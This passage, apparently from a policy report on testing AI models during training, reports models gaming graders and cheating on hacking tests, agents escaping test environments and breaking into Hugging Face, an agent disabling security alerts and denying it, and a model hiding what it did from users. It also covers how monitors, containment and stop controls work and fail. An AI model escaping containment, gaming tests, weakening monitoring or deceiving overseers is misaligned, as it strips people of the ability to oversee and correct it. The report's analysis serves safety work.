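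The models' written reasoning did not clearly show this change. On the researchers' own tests, both checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, so counting such remarks would have missed the difference that comparing the paired copies revealed. A developer could repeat the method on each checkpoint, but this would require extra fine-tuning.

Jose and Stastny give another example of a reassuring test result that failed to predict a model's later behaviour. Before RL, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that learning to cheat would then not make the model misbehave in other ways. Its answers seemed to agree with the documents, even when the researchers argued against them. But after RL, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to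 0.55 on the researchers' scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

### Training away what the checks find

When a check finds bad behaviour, the obvious response is to train the model to behave better. Doing this repeatedly will produce a model that passes the checks, but the developer may not know whether the training removed the problem or only the signs that the checks can detect. Apollo Research worries most about developers who respond to alarming written reasoning by training the model on more pleasant reasoning, because the model may keep its aim and stop writing about it.

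Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a problem can survive such a repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models misbehave widely, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models did well on the standard questions. But the misbehaviour returned when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the training code.

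Mixing in good examples from the start had a similar result. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent good conversation gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent of the same questions when they were put in the code-like format. The experiments were small and artificial, and the good examples reduced the misbehaviour overall. But a developer that checked only with the standard questions would have believed the repair was complete.

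Testers can guard against this by including tests that resemble the training tasks, especially the tasks where the problem first appeared. Developers can also choose repairs that leave less to hide. For example, if a faulty reward taught the model to cheat, the developer can correct the reward and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began, instead of training the existing model to behave better. Restarting discards the computation done since that checkpoint, and it is possible only if the developer kept the checkpoint and knows when the problem started.

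## Can a model do harm before its check is finished?

A model can do harm before its check is finished. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could attack computer systems, agents running on the model left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs. In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet in the middle of its training, and OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes. The known damage was limited. But a test result that comes after a break-in can't prevent it, so a developer that tests during training also has to contain the model, watch it and be able to stop it quickly.

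### Why a test is itself a risk

In RL, unlike in pretraining, a model runs commands, opens files and uses a browser, in thousands of attempts that nobody reviews beforehand. A test of hacking ability gives the model similar tools and a harder target.

The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI switched off the filters that block risky hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do, according to its technical report on the incident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the unreleased model was also less likely than usual to refuse such work. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the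 tasks that the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in.

Good elicitation therefore makes testing riskier, because it gives a stronger and less restrained model more opportunity to cause trouble. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its products could cut attacks on systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. Some of that protection may not make the test less accurate, since telling a model to attack only its assigned target need not make it worse at attacking that target. But filters that block all hacking would prevent the test from measuring how well the model can hack.

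Testing also gives a developer more sets of weights to guard. If each check uses the raw checkpoint, a cooled-down copy, a copy trained not to refuse and a copy fine-tuned to reveal sandbagging, three checks produce 12 sets of weights and thirteen produce 52. Keeping track of them is hard even in an emergency. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the July model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use.

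A test's danger depends on the ability it measures. A model good at hacking can attack the network that contains it, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen can't release one by answering test questions, because that takes materials and laboratory work, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. The main risk from that model is that someone steals or misuses its weights.

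### Which models were involved?

The known cases involve models at different stages. If an unfinished model does harm during training, a test at the end of training would have come too late. Harm done by a released model during a test shows that the test was unsafe, but it is little evidence of when the developer should have tested.

| Case in 2026 | Model | Stage | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Research models | Unfinished | Ordinary training tasks |
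| Hugging Face, July | Internal research model, the main attacker | Unreleased, possibly unfinished | Hacking test |
| Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a smaller part | Released, but tested without its public safeguards | Hacking test |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Internal research model | Unfinished | Training task |
| Anthropic, from April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Mixed | Misconfigured hacking tests |

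The main attacking model's stage of development in July is unclear. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release" model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, and later said it had never planned to release the model. OpenAI stopped all training related to the model on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in, so the agents may have been running on a checkpoint from an unfinished training run.

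### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. Some training tasks were impossible by mistake, because they needed files the agents couldn't reach. Agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages. By 26 May they had used that server to reach the internet. The same day, agents in a separate research job used other people's leaked credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between this activity and the July attack.

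OpenAI had several chances to react. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared server. The leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents' notes meant. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

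Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack and announced it publicly without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

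Outside researchers confirmed the scale of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to that week. The investigators, who describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), spent six days at the company, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

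The incident also made the test a poor measure of what the model could do, and the break-in itself was better evidence than the score. Greenblatt reports that within four hours, agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task. OpenAI's scoring program did not check whether an agent had found its answer by the intended method, so a high score might only have shown that the agents could cheat.

An earlier check might have helped. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the July model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also become more common. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. A developer that tracked these rates during the run could have seen them rise before it gave the model a hacking test. But OpenAI had the advantage of hindsight,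 because it tuned its review to find kinds of behaviour it already knew had happened.

### The escape on 20 September

The September case is the clearest example of an unfinished model acting outside its limits. The model had to identify a blog post's author from a few clues. Its search tool found nothing useful, so it found a gap in the network settings and used it to question a public chatbot, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

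OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI admitted that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had set out a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, but this run continued for about five times that long.

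OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it strengthened its containment. It restarted on 1 October, but did not resume training the model that had escaped.

A test of dangerous capabilities would probably not have prevented the model's escape. Asking a chatbot for help is harmless in itself, and the escape depended more on a mistake in the network settings than on exceptional hacking skill. Monitoring caught the escape while the run was still under way.

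### How serious was the harm?

Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reports that the tests had given the models access to real targets by mistake. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. eWeek's "OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold" says Meta has also disclosed that a model got into a real organisation's systems during a test.

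The harm in these cases was limited and mostly repairable. Companies can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, but they can't take back private data once it has been copied, and OpenAI's agents put some of Hugging Face's private data in public places. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and a model trying to do damage could have done far more with the same access.

The public record is probably incomplete, and it may look harmless partly because of which incidents outsiders happened to notice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public.

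### Are early checkpoints safer to test?

One reply is that a developer should start testing while the model is too weak to do much harm. This is sound advice, but it works only up to the point where the model can break out of its test environment. Call that level of ability *K*. In the notation from the start of the report (alarm level *A*, test shortfall *s*, growth before the next result *g*), a model can reach almost *A + s + g* before a check stops it. The developer therefore needs

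*K ≥ A + s + g*

In the invented example used earlier, the alarm is set at 70, the shortfall is 10 and growth is 15, so the containment has to hold against a model at level 95. If it fails against a model at level 60, the model can escape before any check raises the alarm.

*K* depends on the environment as well as the model. One wrong setting can lower it overnight, as happened in September. It also falls when agents can work together. Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries may get through a barrier that would stop any one of them alone, so testing one agent at a time can make the containment look stronger than it is.

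An early RL checkpoint has already been through pretraining, so it may have learned a great deal about computer security but had less training in how to behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. The models that first got out in May were in RL at the time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a gap here. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, but OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level in September. The July model had not been placed there when it broke into another company. For hacking, at least, strong containment has to start below the threshold for severe harm, because a model may need less skill to escape a flawed test environment than to cause a catastrophe.

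Early testing also does not protect against theft, since a thief can train a weak checkpoint further. Once a model passes *K*, it may be too dangerous to test, a problem that Apollo Research raised.

### What OpenAI has built since

By November 2026, OpenAI had added several layers of protection to its training environment:

- **No live internet.** Frontier models train on a stored copy of parts of the web, where they can still practise searching and using applications. The rule also covers most testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.
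- **Isolation.** Agents work in restricted environments inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate them from the real one. Further barriers cut the whole group of machines off from the internet.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its use of tools. They cover all frontier RL runs and tests, and alert a person if they find a serious problem.
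- **A central stop control.** Every research job must get permission from a system called Control Room before a model produces output. Once staff or a monitor orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the stop works where the model produces its output, so it doesn't depend on each research program to shut itself down. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests, which fixes one fault from September. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to stop the job, and that OpenAI has published no independent results. In September, detection took 15 minutes and stopping took ten times as long. If the alert, the 30-minute rule and the stop control had all worked, the episode would have lasted about 46 minutes at most.

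That would have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the recorded events through its new monitors, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitors because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident. In an earlier replay involving a different unreleased model, the new safeguards still missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged minor.

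Future incidents may also move faster. Once the July agents could run code on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access across several groups of servers. If an attack took only half an hour, a response time of 46 minutes would be too slow.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. It increases the computation needed for development by about 20 percent, so developers will be tempted to cut back on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always reveal its motives. In early October, two agents doing ordinary programming work at OpenAI weakened the monitoring. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitoring component and then denied it. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses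 IA* reports that both had taken routine coding instructions as permission.

### Does containment rescue the reply?

A critic could argue that checks during training don't help, whether or not containment works. If containment can hold a dangerous model, the developer can safely wait until training ends to test it. If it can't, the model may escape before the check is finished.

Even imperfect containment delays a model and makes it easier to catch, which gives testers time to finish. This argument overlooks that because it assumes containment either works completely or not at all. The developer can also use the check results to see when the existing containment is no longer strong enough. The checks also matter for dangers that containment doesn't address, such as an insider who takes the weights of a model that could help make a bioweapon.

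The critic is right that checks alone were never enough. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test could be dangerous, and by 2026 that danger had become real at more than one company. A developer that relies on checks during training therefore has to show that both its tests and its containment work.

Complete isolation may not be practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Clubic, thinks it would require research teams to more or less move into the data centres. OpenAI kept some outside connections for recording results and verifying users. It then had teams of its own agents attack the system, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents also found hidden channels for communicating with one another and ways out of the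 virtual machines. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that they found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators have not verified all of the repairs.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that repeatedly catching models as they try to escape can work for long. His objection becomes stronger as models improve. OpenAI uses its strongest existing models to look for weaknesses, but a frontier run is meant to produce a stronger model, which could find a way out that the older ones missed. OpenAI tries to compensate by giving the attacking teams a lot of computation. This is sensible if the teams get more than the new model's agents could pool among themselves. In July, those agents combined the work of hundreds of separate test runs.

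## Do developers stop when a check gives a warning?

Developers sometimes stop. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on GPT-6 Astra when tests suggested that the model might be able to attack well-defended computer systems unaided. But a very capable model existed by then, and some training on it continued. OpenAI's broadest pauses that year came after its agents had escaped from their test environments.

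### What the rules require

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. Several developers adopted some version of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features their policies share, a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before suitable protections are ready. That wording allows for the capability to come first, so the developer may have to guard a dangerous model while it builds the protections.

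OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter on paper. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. Even a forecast that a model will reach the threshold requires OpenAI to add safeguards. OpenAI had no Critical model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it built one.

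The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, regardless of what its rivals did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that pausing alone could let developers with weaker protections take the lead.

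That is a reasonable worry about a long pause by one company, but every developer can reason the same way. If three companies are equally advanced and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. The condition also means that the promise doesn't apply when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against Anthropic's argument. Its training halt in September 2026 was its second in three months, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* notes, and the company released a new flagship model between the two. But the first halt lasted two weeks and the second 11 days. These halts suggest that a developer can tolerate a short pause, but they don't show that it could tolerate stopping for a year.

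### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal. The company's response to Astra ran as follows:

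- 7 August: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and so was a significant share of its work on Astra.
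- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large RL run.
- 1 September: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level.
- 3 September: OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The evidence became much stronger between the first announcement and the fourth. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

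Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

### Did the warning come before the capability?

OpenAI did not say how far through training Astra was on 7 August, but the evidence suggests it was well past pretraining. The tests covered agentic coding and hacking, which require a model that can already use tools. The two-week pause after the break-in at Hugging Face had halted some of Astra's training. The release began only 27 days after the first announcement.

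The weights that OpenAI could not clear therefore already existed when it raised the alarm. They may not have been fully Critical that day, because OpenAI continued some work on Astra, and further training could have made the model more capable before 1 September. But the safety margin was close to zero. A test designed to warn in time would have given a worrying result while experts could still be confident that the model was below the threshold.

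OpenAI's checks had warned it earlier that it was getting closer to the danger level. It had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it had about six months to decide what protections a Critical model would need. But it prepared late, defining the stronger requirements for its research systems only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

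After the August result, OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to act and went public the next day. It said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

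However, the framework called for a halt to further development, and OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new security rules. This decision can be defended in two ways. Strictly, the rule applied once a model had reached the threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that its model might have reached it. The halt also had to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which it was doing by then.

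The first defence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. The second is a sound reading of the text, but it shows that the rule is weak, because OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard and also judged whether that standard was high enough. As of 18 August, OpenAI had not yet published the promised revision of the framework.

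The restart on 28 August is harder to defend. OpenAI resumed a large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but on 20 September a different research model escaped. The requirements had improved OpenAI's monitoring but had not made its containment reliable.

### Pauses after tests and pauses after incidents

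Testing during training can answer the objection that it comes too late only if developers stop because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong. There are few examples of this on record. A pause after an incident shows only that a developer will react to damage or embarrassment.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic did not have to stop because the protections were ready, and acting on a warning is much easier for a developer that has prepared for it.

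OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by a model built for very long tasks during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught these failures, so the company had no earlier warning to act on. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

That summer, Anthropic also halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It reported this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing its models' break-ins.

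The clearest case of a test stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in late September. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

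These tests measured how the model tended to behave, and the release candidate already existed, so this was not a capability check during training. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by shelving the model, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to train the same base model further with RL. Altman described the decision as a normal one about a product that would not have been good for users. It would be much harder for a developer to shelve a model that was very good at hacking but behaved well with customers.

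| Case | What prompted the response | What the developer stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Capability tests | Nothing | Release with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | Misbehaviour in internal use | Staff access | Limited access restored |
| OpenAI's deployment models, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident | RL training | Resumed after two weeks |
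| GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Capability tests | Work below the new security rules | Resumed in stages |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, August 2026 | The incident and the Astra tests | The whole run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier RL environments, summer 2026 | Probably its own incidents | Training in those environments | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Escape during training | Training and evaluation | Resumed after 11 days |
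| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of behaviour | Public release | Shelved |

In September, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, although it announced the pause after the Astra result and discussed the two together. The best examples of a capability check interrupting development are therefore the partial pause on Astra and the delay to the large RL run, though that delay had two causes. No developer in these cases permanently ended a run because a checkpoint had come close to a capability threshold.

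### Safety cases before training continues

Under a rule that stops training when a test shows danger, the run continues by default. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) for frontier RL. With these, the run would wait by default if the evidence were missing or unclear.

The Indian Express describes three parts to the proposed guidelines. To prevent misbehaviour, developers would review the training data, use graders that penalise cheating, and track how often the model recognises tests, blocking the run if the rate passes a set limit. To contain the model, they would attack their own test environments using checkpoints from frontier runs and fix any weaknesses they found. Live monitoring would alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it did harm. Developers would also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody could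 alter.

Having the newest checkpoint attack the containment is a good use of checkpoints, though it has little to do with measuring danger. It is a harder test than an attack by older models, but the developer also has to contain the new checkpoint during the exercise.

According to Mowshowitz, the proposal would also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each to approve, and staff would record their dissent beforehand by describing how the run could go wrong. He would add the board and members of the technical staff. Adding them would help because a research lead and a chief scientist both answer for the company's progress. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

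OpenAI has put some of this into practice. Raj reported that by November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

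Reviews between stages cannot catch a model that becomes dangerous within the research stage, where a long RL run may make it much more capable. The safety case for the run therefore has to set a capability level at which someone must review the model again, because a case written for a weaker checkpoint gives little evidence about a stronger one.

The standard of evidence is also unsettled. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks completing the full list would greatly improve on current practice but still would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

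### What outside assessors can see

If the company that wants to continue also judges the evidence, outsiders need some way to check its judgment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro quotes it as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records.
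- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded attempts to subvert safeguards and whether the company would detect such attempts.
- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It plans a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which develops methods for examining the inside of models, will analyse them during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

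METR's assessment goes well beyond testing a finished model through its public service. It comes closest to providing what is needed to answer the objection that testing comes too late, because METR can compare checkpoints with what the monitors reported at the time.

But these terms give outside evaluators less than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The assessors are on short pilots without access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion takes place. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. It acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's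 parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's main criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. All three thought the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted.

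Some limits are reasonable, because every person with access to weights and security systems adds to the risk of theft. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

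Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the largest gap in assessing whether a developer acts on warnings. METR might notice an ignored alert in the run it studies, but nobody is assigned to compare each warning with the decision that followed.

### Why stopping is hard

A developer deciding whether to pause has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain harm. In simple terms, pausing is worthwhile if

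*q × H > C*

Here *q* is the probability that a pause would prevent a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would cause, and *C* is the cost of the pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs $200 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion. Pausing is then worthwhile for society if *q* is above 0.2 percent.

The company would not bear all of that harm. If it expected to pay for 5 percent of it, a pause would be in its own financial interest only if *q* were above 4 percent. If *q* were below that but above the public's lower threshold, the public would want a pause but the company would lose money by it. A few days of testing is unlikely to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent one, so a company with an ambiguous result could easily believe whichever estimate suits it.

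Lawsuits could narrow this gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails. But neither state's request specifies what test result should make a company stop.

Money already spent on a run should not affect the decision whether to stop, because stopping will not bring it back. It probably does anyway, since the people deciding may have spent months on the project. A pause loses less than it seems to, because the developer can resume from the checkpoint and use some of the idle chips for other work. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first.

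Competition affects the checks as well as how developers respond to them. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a *Financial Times* report that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it kept safety a priority by using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Automation can make a short test more informative, but a shorter testing period leaves less time to resolve a doubtful result before the release date.

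Developers could reduce this pressure by pausing together. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its own strongest new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. That way, a company that paused first would not necessarily fall behind. He did not ask for a public commitment because competition law complicates open agreements of this kind. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wants international standards instead, arguing that they would help with such collective-action problems.

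A developer can also settle more of the decision in advance. OpenAI's framework sets scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research first. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can reject them. For Astra, 25 days passed between the first public doubt and a firm conclusion. A rule that training stops during the deeper research, unless the safeguards for the higher level are already in place, would protect the public even if the result stayed ambiguous.
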